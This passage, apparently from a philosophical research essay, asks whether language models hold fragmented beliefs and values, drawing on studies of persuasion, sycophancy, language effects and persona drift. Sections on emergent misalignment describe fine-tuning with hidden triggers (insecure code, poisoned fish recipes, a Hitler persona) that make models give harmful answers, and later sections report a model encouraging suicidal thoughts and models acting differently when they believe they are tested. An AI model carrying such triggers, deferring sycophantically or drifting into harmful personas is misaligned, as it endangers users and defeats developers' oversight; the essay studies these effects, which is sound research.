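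Even on this view, it is hard to say when there are two fragments rather than one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases with access to only one at a time and having one database with access to only half of it. They say they don't know what evidence would show whether someone missed a piece of information because her memory was badly organised or because she searched it badly.

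In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez poses a dilemma for any defender of fragments, which risk either explaining little or being empirically refuted. If behaviour defines fragments, citing them may only restate the behaviour. If they are structures in memory, psychologists may find that memory has no such structures, as Norby expects. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* raises a related dilemma about people whose implicit biases conflict with their explicit attitudes. If beliefs are dispositions, calling them fragmented merely redescribes the conflict. If beliefs are stored representations, the conflict is explained by which ones the person can access, and dividing them into fragments adds nothing.

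The first half of Murez's dilemma is less of a problem than it sounds. A description of behaviour can be informative if it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour it covers and lets us predict what the agent will do next. "He is left-handed" also only describes behaviour, but it lets us predict which hand he will use to throw a ball.

### Failures of processing

Some failures that look like fragmentation may come from difficulty combining information the mind has already found. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines making a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. Someone could have explained the danger to him step by step, and he would already have known each step. A fragmentationist might say that he kept the relevant facts in separate fragments. Schwarz finds this too crude, because a player in his position can usually put two or three of the facts together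 and act on the result, but not seven or eight. In a fragmented model, any number of facts in the same fragment can be combined freely.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops a similar idea into a rival theory. It describes a simple machine that receives two logical formulas and has a limited time to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. The machine can get from formula s₁ to s₂ in time, and from s₂ to s₃, but not from s₁ to s₃, so it reports the two short entailments and misses the long one. Since it follows the same procedure in every situation, there is no reason to say it has several bodies of belief.

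An access table has trouble with an agent like this. The paper adapts an objection by Bjerring and Tang, which supposes that both short entailments are obvious to the agent in a single elicitation condition c. The probability function in that row has to respect them both, so

P_c(s₁) ≤ P_c(s₂) ≤ P_c(s₃)

and the row also contains the information that s₁ entails s₃. The table then predicts that the agent can report the long entailment in c, which she can't. Elga and Rayo used a similar chain to argue against describing a person with a single function that respects only obvious entailments, and here the chain causes trouble inside one of their own rows. They could reply that she considers the two steps in different conditions, but that is hard to believe of someone who answers both questions within a minute.

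The paper also reinterprets Lewis's example of the street and the railway. A fragment in which the street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it must also contain the conclusion that the railway doesn't run north–south. The paper argues that Lewis may never have drawn that conclusion, in which case no fragment contained it. He would then have held both beliefs alongside his belief that the railway runs north–south, without comparing the three.

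Asking Lewis on Nassau Street which way the trains run would help decide between the two accounts. If he says "east and west", he is using a consistent picture of the town that differs from the one he uses on the train, and fragmentation describes him well. If he says "north and south", points north at right angles to the street, and still insists that the railway runs parallel to it, then all his beliefs are available at once and he just hasn't combined them.

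The same contrast applies to language models. Failures of processing should become more common as the number of steps grows, and less common when the model can write out its reasoning before answering. Conflicts between fragments should depend on the setting, even for questions that take only one step. Written reasoning makes the contrast somewhat less clear, because it becomes part of the context and could bring a different fragment into use. But if a model contradicts itself only on long problems, and does so in every setting, there is little reason to attribute the contradictions to fragments.

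### What would count as a fragment in a language model

A researcher can put a question to fresh instances of a model any number of times and vary it however she likes. A multiple-choice question with four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so ten wordings give 240 versions. Each version could count as its own elicitation condition, and the model may change its answer between any two of them. The models Freedman and Toni tested sometimes changed their choices when a problem was merely repeated or reordered. A table with a row for every version would mostly record chance and minor effects of wording and order.

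Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect a fragmented mind to give independent responses to the same stimulus when irrelevant features of the context change. This can't serve as a test for language models by itself. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will change its answers on every subject when options A and B are swapped, even though the order is irrelevant. These changes all come from one habit, which isn't a belief about any of the subjects.

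Elga and Rayo's balance between fit and economy suggests stricter criteria. A small number of triggers should account for the changes, and a researcher should be able to name them before looking at the answers. "The model is doing a programming job with software tools" is a plausible trigger because it covers many different prompts. If the supposed fragment comes and goes when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the options, the programming job didn't trigger it.

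Many answers should also change together coherently, because a single changed answer has too many possible explanations. If a model thinks a certain fault is less likely to cause harm when it is doing agent tasks than when it is chatting, it should also recommend fewer precautions during those tasks and assign a lower probability to customer complaints. Within each setting, the answers should be consistent. Egan insists that some pattern of behaviour must make it wrong to explain an agent by its beliefs and desires. For a supposed fragment, that pattern would be the model contradicting itself about the harm as often within agent tasks as between agent tasks and chats.

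The last criterion is that the table must predict answers that weren't used to build it. Suppose a researcher works out a model's two rows from half of her questions, then uses them to predict the model's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions in each setting. Random guessing would get all ten right in a given setting about once in a thousand attempts. A table that only lists past answers predicts new ones no better than guessing.

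But prediction alone isn't enough. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having any beliefs, like a model that always picks the first option. He also warns that any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. On his view, the predictions have to depend on beliefs that a more or less rational agent could have in the circumstances.

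Rational agents also respond to what a question tells them. Aronowitz uses this point against Egan's claim that Lucille's two questions about the youngest von Trapp child require the same information. The second question supplies the name, so Lucille needs to know less to answer it. We would expect most people to do better on it, whether or not their beliefs are fragmented. Aronowitz contrasts this with someone who finds it easier to answer while spinning in a circle, even though spinning gives him no information about the answer. Elga and Rayo's table would record both cases the same way.

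A language model receives only text, and most text carries information. A model that gives more cautious advice after reading that the user is a nurse on a children's ward may simply have learned something relevant. Before calling such a change a switch of fragments, a researcher should ask whether an agent with one consistent set of beliefs would have made the same change after reading the same text.

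The novel about the hollow Moon requires a different check: the user can break off and ask whether the Moon is really hollow. If the model answers no, it was only going along with the story, like the woman who let the gold tooth pass. If it insists that the Moon is hollow and recommends that a space agency plan its next landing accordingly, the premise has begun to guide its behaviour outside the story.

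### A unified agent that behaves in the same way

A model may have only one set of beliefs even if a single trigger reliably changes its behaviour. For example, the invented model reports a software fault in a chat but not the same fault during an agent task. Its silence could come from a belief fragment that assigns harm a lower probability, or a value fragment that gives the harm less weight. It could also come from a unified agent that believes harm is likely after a chat and unlikely after an agent task, perhaps because it thinks engineers review all the code from agent tasks before anyone uses it, while nobody checks what a user does after a chat.

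The unified agent assigns a 0.6 probability to a fault causing harm if it comes up in a chat, and 0.1 if the same fault comes up in an agent task. It always counts the harm as a loss of 5 and the trouble of reporting as a loss of 1. The agent with a belief fragment bases each action on exactly the same numbers, so we couldn't tell the two agents apart from any record of what they did about the fault.

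The difference is that the unified agent has both opinions wherever it is. To bring this out, a researcher can ask about both cases in both settings. During a chat she asks how likely harm is if the fault comes up in a chat, and how likely it is if the fault comes up in an agent task. Then she interrupts an agent task and asks the same two questions. The agents should give these probabilities:

| Agent | In a chat, about the chat case | In a chat, about the agent-task case | In an agent task, about the chat case | In an agent task, about the agent-task case |
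|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| With a belief fragment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With a value fragment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The unified agent's answers depend only on which case the question is about, while the answers of an agent with a belief fragment depend only on the setting in which the researcher asks. Questions about probability don't reveal a value fragment, but the researcher can look for one by asking how bad the harm would be in both cases and both settings. An agent with a value fragment would rate the harm at 5 for both cases in a chat and at 1 for both cases in an agent task. A unified agent might rate the two cases differently, but it would give the same pair of ratings in both settings.

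The questions should be about the harm, not about the model, because an agent with fragmented beliefs may know how it would answer in another context. Lewis, for example, could have learned from a friend that he always pointed the other way on the train. Both contexts should also contain the same facts about the fault and any later review. Otherwise, a unified agent might answer differently in each because it had different information.

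Better wording won't remove one limit of the test, because a model makes every report in some context. Asking about the harm in the middle of an agent task may itself trigger the chat fragment. The agent with a belief fragment would then answer 0.6 every time, like the agent with a value fragment, and would seem to have only one opinion about the harm.

The model's actions provide a partial check. If the harm counts as a loss of 5, staying silent makes sense only when the probability of harm is below 0.2. A model that stays silent and then puts the probability at 0.6 was either not using that probability or not counting the loss as 5. Researchers can vary the evidence and the stakes within the task to help decide which. But the model still acts in some context, so they can only compare what it does in different conditions.

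### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's experiment meets several of these criteria. It used one number per case, z, to account for a model's responses to 16 prompts. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model and domain, they used about 80 per cent of the cases to fit and tune the equations that connect z with each response, and kept the rest for testing. In one test, they inferred z from the model's three reports of how likely the event was and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. In the other, they did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses.

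A harder test used one equation for all the prompts that stated a threshold, a bet or the relative cost of errors:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the probability at which the instructions make it worth saying yes, such as one third for a bet that gains two points or loses one. The further the model's degree of belief rises above τ, the more likely the model is to say yes. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, for instance using kidney disease and Werewolf to predict decisions about social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new, explaining roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

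The number, z, is also easy to find. When Smolin and Wilder inferred it only from the language model's answer to a plain request for a probability, they kept over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the best predictive models. So for these language models and questions, the model's reported belief is close to what guides its decisions.

The most direct evidence against fragments came from giving each case a second number. The equation for a yes-or-no decision j became

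logit Pr(yes to j | z₁, z₂) = α_j + β_j1 · logit(z₁) + β_j2 · logit(z₂)

The version with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, could describe a model that uses one body of belief to estimate probabilities and another to bet. Suppose its estimates depended mainly on a patient's age and its bets mainly on whether the patient had high blood pressure. The estimates and bets would then rank patients differently, so no single number could reproduce both. With two, z₁ could follow the estimates while the bets gave more weight to z₂. Smolin and Wilder tried this for all nine models in all three domains, and the predictions were almost identical to those from one number. Allowing a more flexible curve between z and the responses didn't help either.

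The result doesn't exclude every kind of fragment, however. Two fragments may rank all the cases in the same order and differ only in how high they put the probabilities. Suppose that a fragment lowers every probability by the same amount k on the logit scale. If the original equation for a decision was α + β · logit(z), it becomes

α + β · [logit(z) − k] = (α − βk) + β · logit(z)

so a single z still fits and only the constant changes. In the software example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 corresponds to a k of about 2.6. If the agent's other probabilities fell by the same amount, an observer who assumed that it kept its chat beliefs would conclude that it now reports a fault only when harm is more than 77 per cent likely, when in fact it still reports above 20 per cent. He would mistake a change of belief for a change of threshold.

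The weaker models' reluctance to bet is a difference of this kind. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain it, but a fragment with uniformly lower probabilities would fit the same data. Such a fragment is much less plausible for the strongest model, because its fitted thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder found that belief also depended on the instance. About half the variation in a model's answers came from its own earlier reasoning. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate passages about each of 30 cases per domain, without committing to a probability, and then gave a probability five times after each passage. In a larger version with 20 passages per case, the researchers put all 16 prompts to the model after each passage. Responses generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they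 followed the same passage. But responses that followed different passages still predicted one another to some extent, so instances with the same weights tended to have similar beliefs.

Each passage therefore produced a small set of consistent answers, which meets one of the criteria for a fragment. The answers don't meet the requirement of few triggers, because the passages were different every time and each was an argument about a single patient, player or experiment. An agent with one set of beliefs may also reach different conclusions on different days because different considerations occur to it. The case for fragments would be stronger if the passages fell into a few recurring types, such as suspicious and trusting, and if each type produced the same attitude in new cases.

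Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that a capable model keeps one set of factual beliefs for estimating and another for acting on the same short request. They provide little evidence about models that have adopted a persona or spent hours in conversation with a user, because the experiment included neither. Wilder leaves open whether a model whose personas behave very differently is one agent or a platform that simulates several.

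### Rewording questions about values

Because most of Smolin and Wilder's prompts fixed the stakes, their results don't show whether a model's own values stay the same when the wording changes. Moore, Deshpande and Yang examined this in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), using about eight thousand questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into several languages. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, were relatively consistent on all these measures, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

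Those models are now several generations old, but Freedman and Toni's more recent results support the same conclusion. They found fairly stable priorities, which would be impossible if every new problem brought out a new set of values. Neither study suggests that a theorist needs a separate row for each wording.

A model's answers about euthanasia might be inconsistent because it has no settled view and answers more or less at random, or because it has one view that gives weight to both sides, so its answer changes easily. It might also have two value fragments, one that puts a patient's choice first and another that puts preserving life first. Only two fragments should produce two consistent groups of answers, with the same feature of the context determining which group the model draws on for related questions, such as those about refusing treatment. A paraphrase is unlikely to contain such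 a feature, because its writer tries to change only the words.

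## Which contexts shift a model's values

Larger changes of context are a more promising place to look for fragmentation than paraphrases. A long argument, a cue from training, a different language or an intimate conversation can each change what a model says it values, and sometimes what it does. The model may have switched fragments, but it may instead have revised its opinion because of evidence or arguments in the context, or be complying with what the user seems to want. Its answers may also vary without any pattern.

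### Debate and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compared models' answers before and after they had debated a subject or read about it. In the debates, two models from different developers argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and another would refuse as unsafe. For the reading, each model received up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

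The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour separately, by giving the model a task with software tools in which each possible action implied a stance, then using another model to classify the stance its actions expressed. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
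|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Reading changed Grok 4's stated beliefs the most, in 27.2 per cent of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but in-depth reading consistently moved stated beliefs towards the politics of the text, which chance alone would not do.

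The gaps between stated belief and behaviour could mean that a model, like Ron with his chess, has one fragment for talking and another for acting, but the totals can't establish this because they don't show whether the same questions changed in both columns. A single attitude could also produce different totals if answers were harder or easier to change than actions. In conversations with two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated beliefs early, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A single attitude that shifted gradually could produce this pattern if changing an answer took a smaller shift than changing an action, but that wouldn't explain why Claude 4 Sonnet ended up changing its behaviour more often than its answers.

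### Why a fresh conversation proves little

When a person's old opinion returns without new evidence, as Lewis's did on his walk home, he probably never really changed his mind. Asking a model the question again in a new conversation may not be as reliable a test.

Starting a fresh conversation can't show whether a model revised its opinion for good reasons or switched fragments. The model returns to its old answer in both cases, because the new conversation has the same weights and none of the earlier context, so each answer is exactly as likely as it was before the debate or the reading. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but those notes are then part of the new context.

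A better test stays within the conversation. Suppose a debate has turned a model against assisted dying. The researcher moves the same conversation on to a programming job and, partway through, asks about assisted dying again. If the model revised its opinion, the new answer should persist, since the arguments are still in the context. If it switched to a fragment that it uses only when debating, the old answer should return. If the old answer does return, she should also ask the model to set out the arguments from the debate, to check that it hasn't lost track of them. If it can recite them all and still gives its original answer, it has probably switched fragments. To test for compliance, she can have the user change sides without offering any new argument and see whether the model follows.

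*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured answers straight after the debate or reading, so it doesn't show how long the changes would have lasted. To test what caused the changes, the researchers took ten political questions and six texts and masked the sentences closest in meaning to each question. After reading the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90.0 per cent of cases, both with nothing masked and with the 200 closest sentences masked. The paper concludes that the general framing of the texts causes the shifts more than any specific information does.

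If that is right, reading a conservative book might activate a whole conservative outlook, which would be a fragment. But a text of 80,000 words has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them leaves most of its argument intact. When Grok 4 read only the ten closest sentences from the conservative texts, it still changed its stated belief in 76.7 per cent of cases. Either the closest sentences or the rest of the book was nearly enough by itself, as we'd expect of a book that argues for its position throughout. Each percentage is also based on only about 30 text-question pairs. A stronger test would ask about subjects unrelated to the book, to see whether the model's answers became more conservative there too.

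### Arguments or approval

If the models in the debates were responding to evidence, good evidence should have moved them more than bad. The same study had one model try to persuade another using five techniques, including supplying relevant facts and pointing out that high-status people held the view (called elite cues). Facts changed GPT-5's stated beliefs in 72.7 per cent of cases and elite cues in 64.4 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, both techniques worked in 24.4 per cent of cases, and with DeepSeek V3.1 elite cues did slightly better. Technique made no significant difference to the behaviour of GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet.

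This looks like *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's views even against their better judgement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of it is a clumsy form of belief revision. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varying who made it. An expert, a reference work or a lookup tool changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. When the prompt stated how accurate a source had been, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

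The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told some models that the user would see their answer and others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, whereas a model that was only being polite should have returned to the right answer when the user couldn't see it. Still, an unsupported claim changed the models' answers more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so the speaker's identity matters somewhat.

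On this account, some models are more open to persuasion than others, whoever is persuading them. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent, and half of these suggestions were correct. Instructions that made a model less sycophantic also made it less willing to accept good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off for several methods, including some that retrain the model.

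All of this concerns questions with a correct answer, where a source can have a record of accuracy. No one has such a record on euthanasia, so approval may matter more there. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested ten models in five-turn conversations with simulated users on ten topics. In a sample of 300 conversations, the model gave the same verdict at the first and last turns in only 31.5 per cent. In 26.6 per cent, it was neutral or declined to answer at first and ended by agreeing with the claim. Models typically started out balanced and drifted towards whichever side the user took.

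A rational agent that hears only one side of an argument can also move towards that side. But a language model's training text presumably contains the standard arguments about euthanasia many times over, so repeating some of them should hardly shift its position. If its position does shift, the model is either giving too much weight to the current context or deferring to the user. Many of these models also started out neutral, so they had no stated view to abandon.

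The debate results therefore look more like careless revision than a switch, though compliance probably also contributes on moral and political questions. The results can be explained without assuming that the model had a second set of values before the debate. The reading results are harder to classify because a change of outlook remains possible, but revision explains them at least as well.

### A cue learned in training

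In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice, to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, with "misaligned" meaning contrary to what the developers intended. The rate of misaligned answers depended on context, rising from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompt resembled a coding task.

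In later experiments, the harmful answers almost disappeared without such a cue. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the training data, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The rate also rose from zero to 8.7 per cent when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

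Code had a stronger effect. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. With the instruction, the rate was 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

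These results meet the criteria for a fragment better than any of the debate results. The researchers could name the triggers in advance because they knew the training data. The changed answers covered many subjects, including money, boredom and what the model would wish for, and most had no counterpart in the training examples. Revision is an unlikely explanation, since a request for a Python string is not evidence that harming people is acceptable. A user who mentions a fishing trip gives no sign of wanting harmful advice, which rules out compliance. Unstructured variation does not explain a difference between zero and 22.3 per cent across several separately trained models.

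A single set of values with a built-in exception could also explain why a model gives harmful advice to anglers but not to motorists. Models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested, for instance, and this can be one consistent policy rather than two fragments. But that policy has a recognisable purpose, and it's hard to think of one for treating anglers differently. To check, a researcher could ask the model in an ordinary chat what someone should tell a person who is bored on a fishing trip. If the model recommends something safe, it doesn't hold the exception as a general view.

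The low rates are a more serious difficulty. Even with the Python instruction, more than three quarters of the answers were not misaligned. Perhaps the cue brings a harmful fragment into use in 22.3 per cent of conversations and leaves the rest alone. Or perhaps every answer in every conversation has a 22.3 per cent chance of being harmful. The two possibilities differ if the model answers five questions in one conversation. On the first, all five answers would be harmful in about 22 per cent of conversations. On the second, assuming the same rate for every question, that would happen with probability

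0.223⁵ ≈ 0.00055

or about once in 1,800 conversations. Dubiński and colleagues' figures come from single questions, so they don't distinguish these. A conversation would not be a perfect test either, because one harmful answer in the context could make the next more likely.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can take on a character's name without reliably taking on his values. It used 3,000 ordinary training examples and 90 questions and answers, written in an unusual format, that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Models trained on this set usually behave normally, but with the unusual format they sometimes give their name as Hitler and voice some of his attitudes. Dubiński and colleagues' version added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, which was meant to explain away the odd answers. With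 both the format and that instruction present, the models gave their name as Hitler almost every time, but only 13 per cent of their answers to the general questions were misaligned.

The triggers in this experiment were also hard to predict. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back the Hitler persona, and so could "When roleplaying, be funny!" With the second instruction, some copies of the model never gave Hitler's name and others gave it 90 per cent of the time, though they differed only in the random settings of their training. A theorist who had to find such triggers by trial and error would struggle to keep the access table short.

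A cue's presence in training is not enough to tie a separate set of attitudes to it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each opening with an arbitrary trigger such as a session number. The bad behaviour spread well beyond prompts with the trigger. On a measure where higher scores mean the behaviour was more confined to the trigger, the models averaged 19.9, and only 8.2 when the trigger was a string of digits. Adding a training term that preserved the model's ordinary character raised the scores to between 56.6 and 65.4, while the behaviour under the trigger stayed about as bad.

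The trained cues are the best candidates so far for value fragments, and "switch" accurately describes what the Python instruction does. But experimenters deliberately trained these models on harmful data, so the results show that a language model can be divided in this way, not that the models people ordinarily use are.

### The language of the question

People who speak different languages often differ in their values, and a model learns from text in many languages, so it might have a separate set of values for each. The results of *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) seem to fit this. Every model tested gave answers that were furthest towards the libertarian left in English, and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between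 answers to questions about rival countries in English, Russian, French and Chinese.

In the most informative study of moral judgement, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the language of the story a model reads from the language it reasons in, which usually change together. They collected 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese source, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models then judged the conflicts in all four combinations of story language and written reasoning language. For example, one model read about wealthy parents who refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test, and it condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

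The language of the reasoning affected verdicts about twice as much as the language of the story. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of "at fault" verdicts on the Reddit conflicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the story language. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

To find out whether the models' priorities had changed, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to the verdicts:

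logit Pr(at fault) = β₀ + Σ β_d · m_d

Here m_d scores how prominent the story makes a moral consideration d, such as care, equality, loyalty or authority, and β_d measures how that consideration affects the verdict. The constant β₀ measures how readily the model blames anyone at all. Changing the language mainly changed β₀. The order of the β_d stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be an identical order). If a model had an English value fragment and a Chinese one, that order should change with the language, with loyalty, say, moving above equality.

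A change in the constant alone can reverse many verdicts. Suppose it is 0.5 lower in Chinese than in English. A story with a 55 per cent chance of an "at fault" verdict in English would then have a 43 per cent chance in Chinese, so the likelier verdict changes. A story with a 90 per cent chance in English would still have about an 84 per cent chance in Chinese. The reversals come from close cases, where a slightly more lenient model can reach a different verdict without any change in its principles.

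The models may have been more lenient in Chinese simply because they deliberated less. Their Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The leniency could also reflect a difference in values, if the models give more weight to avoiding wrongful blame in Chinese, but that explanation is less simple. Li and colleagues also say that the reasoning language brings out "genuinely different moral frameworks", but they base this on a closer look at particular cases. Their regression covers hundreds of stories and is better evidence about a model's general priorities.

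A more direct test for separate fragments is to change a model's opinions in one language and check whether they also change in others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first tested 15 models on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Among the six models that gave reasonably stable answers, they found few differences between languages, mostly about environmental protection. They then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English party manifestos. Both models' opinions shifted almost uniformly across all five languages.

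Training in English also changed the German opinions, which should have stayed mostly the same if they belonged to a separate fragment. This is better evidence than comparing answers in the two languages, because two separate fragments could happen to agree. The experiment doesn't show that the same holds for Chinese or Arabic, or for much larger models.

Much of the remaining variation between languages has no obvious structure. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gave models 62 political statements in each of many languages and scored the answers on a scale where zero is neutral. The average was −2.49 for Portuguese but −0.03 for Spanish, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that don't overlap. The two languages are so closely related that the gap seems more likely to come from the translations than from a difference in their speakers' values. For many languages, the interval included zero. *One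 Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 models' moral judgements in six languages with people's judgements. The models generally matched people best in English, even when the human judgements came from Chinese speakers. If the models had a Chinese set of values, we would expect them to match Chinese speakers best in Chinese. The paper concludes that changing the language changes the judgements without making the underlying moral concepts more specific to the local culture.

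For the languages and models in these studies, one set of priorities with a shifting threshold, plus some unstructured variation, is a better description than a separate fragment for each language.

### Drift from the assistant character

Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful assistant, but this character is not completely stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an old model, LLaMA-2-70B, moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the models' internal activity to score how close each reply was to the assistant character and to other characters, such as a bard or a ghost.

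Other models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own nature, even though no one had asked the model to play a part. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

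The change seems to depend mostly on the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests that it builds up over a conversation. The content of a user's message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in how close the next reply was to the assistant character, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists tended to produce assistant-like replies, and emotional disclosures tended to produce replies further from the assistant character. Lu and colleagues note that each message also depends on the conversation before it, so the influence of the latest message is not fully separate from that of the earlier conversation.

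This pattern is evidence against revision. A model that had gradually revised its values should keep the new ones when the subject changes, but these models' values seem to depend on the kind of message they have just received, much as Lewis's opinion depended on his surroundings. The triggers are also few and easy to name. One could test this directly by interrupting a therapy-like conversation with a technical question and asking about the model's priorities before, during and after the interruption.

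The evidence that values change along with the character is weaker. Lu and colleagues had each model play one of 275 roles, then made a harmful request in the next turn, such as asking for help with a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave harmful answers more often as the demon. A model that leaves the assistant character therefore doesn't always take on the same values.

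Compliance explains some of these answers as well. Lu and colleagues also tested instructions designed to make models misbehave, such as telling them to speak as an extremist who favours sabotage. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5 per cent to 65.3–88.5 per cent. A model that answers in character is following instructions, as it would be if asked to write a novel about a hollow Moon, though its advice may be just as dangerous. Changes that no instruction asked for are better evidence that a model's values have shifted, but even then the model may be matching the user's mood.

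Drift from the assistant character therefore resembles a switch between value fragments in how it comes and goes, but it hasn't yet been shown to be one. A harmful answer to one request doesn't reveal how a model ranks outcomes. To find a ranking, researchers would have to give the model many related choices about honesty, comfort and risk to the user during these conversations, and see whether its answers followed one stable order there and a different one during the coding sessions.

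## How training could create separate fragments

The fish-recipe and insecure-code experiments used data chosen to cause problems. Ordinary training might also divide a model, without anyone intending it, because its text and tasks come from very different settings. Bendaña and Mandelbaum give a detailed account of how settings could divide a person's beliefs. It consists of five theses about how people store beliefs, each with a possible counterpart in a language model.

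| Thesis | Claim about people | Possible counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | People store information in separate structures, and the mind can access each one without the others | A model has trouble combining facts that it learned separately |
| Inconsistency | Contradictory beliefs in the same fragment set off a process that removes the contradiction, but contradictory beliefs in different fragments need not | A model's answers agree within a context but may conflict between contexts |
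| Locality | Learning normally changes one fragment at a time | Training in one type of context has little effect on behaviour in others |
| Redundancy | Several fragments may each contain a copy of the same belief | A model stores the same fact several times, under different cues |
| Multiple resistance | The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to revise | Facts found throughout the training text are the hardest to dislodge |

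The rival view is the "web of belief", a metaphor associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this view, all of a person's beliefs form one network, which stays consistent by adjusting as a whole. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the evidence favours fragments, but they don't claim to have refuted the web, and they suspect the truth is somewhere between the two.

### How settings might divide a person's beliefs

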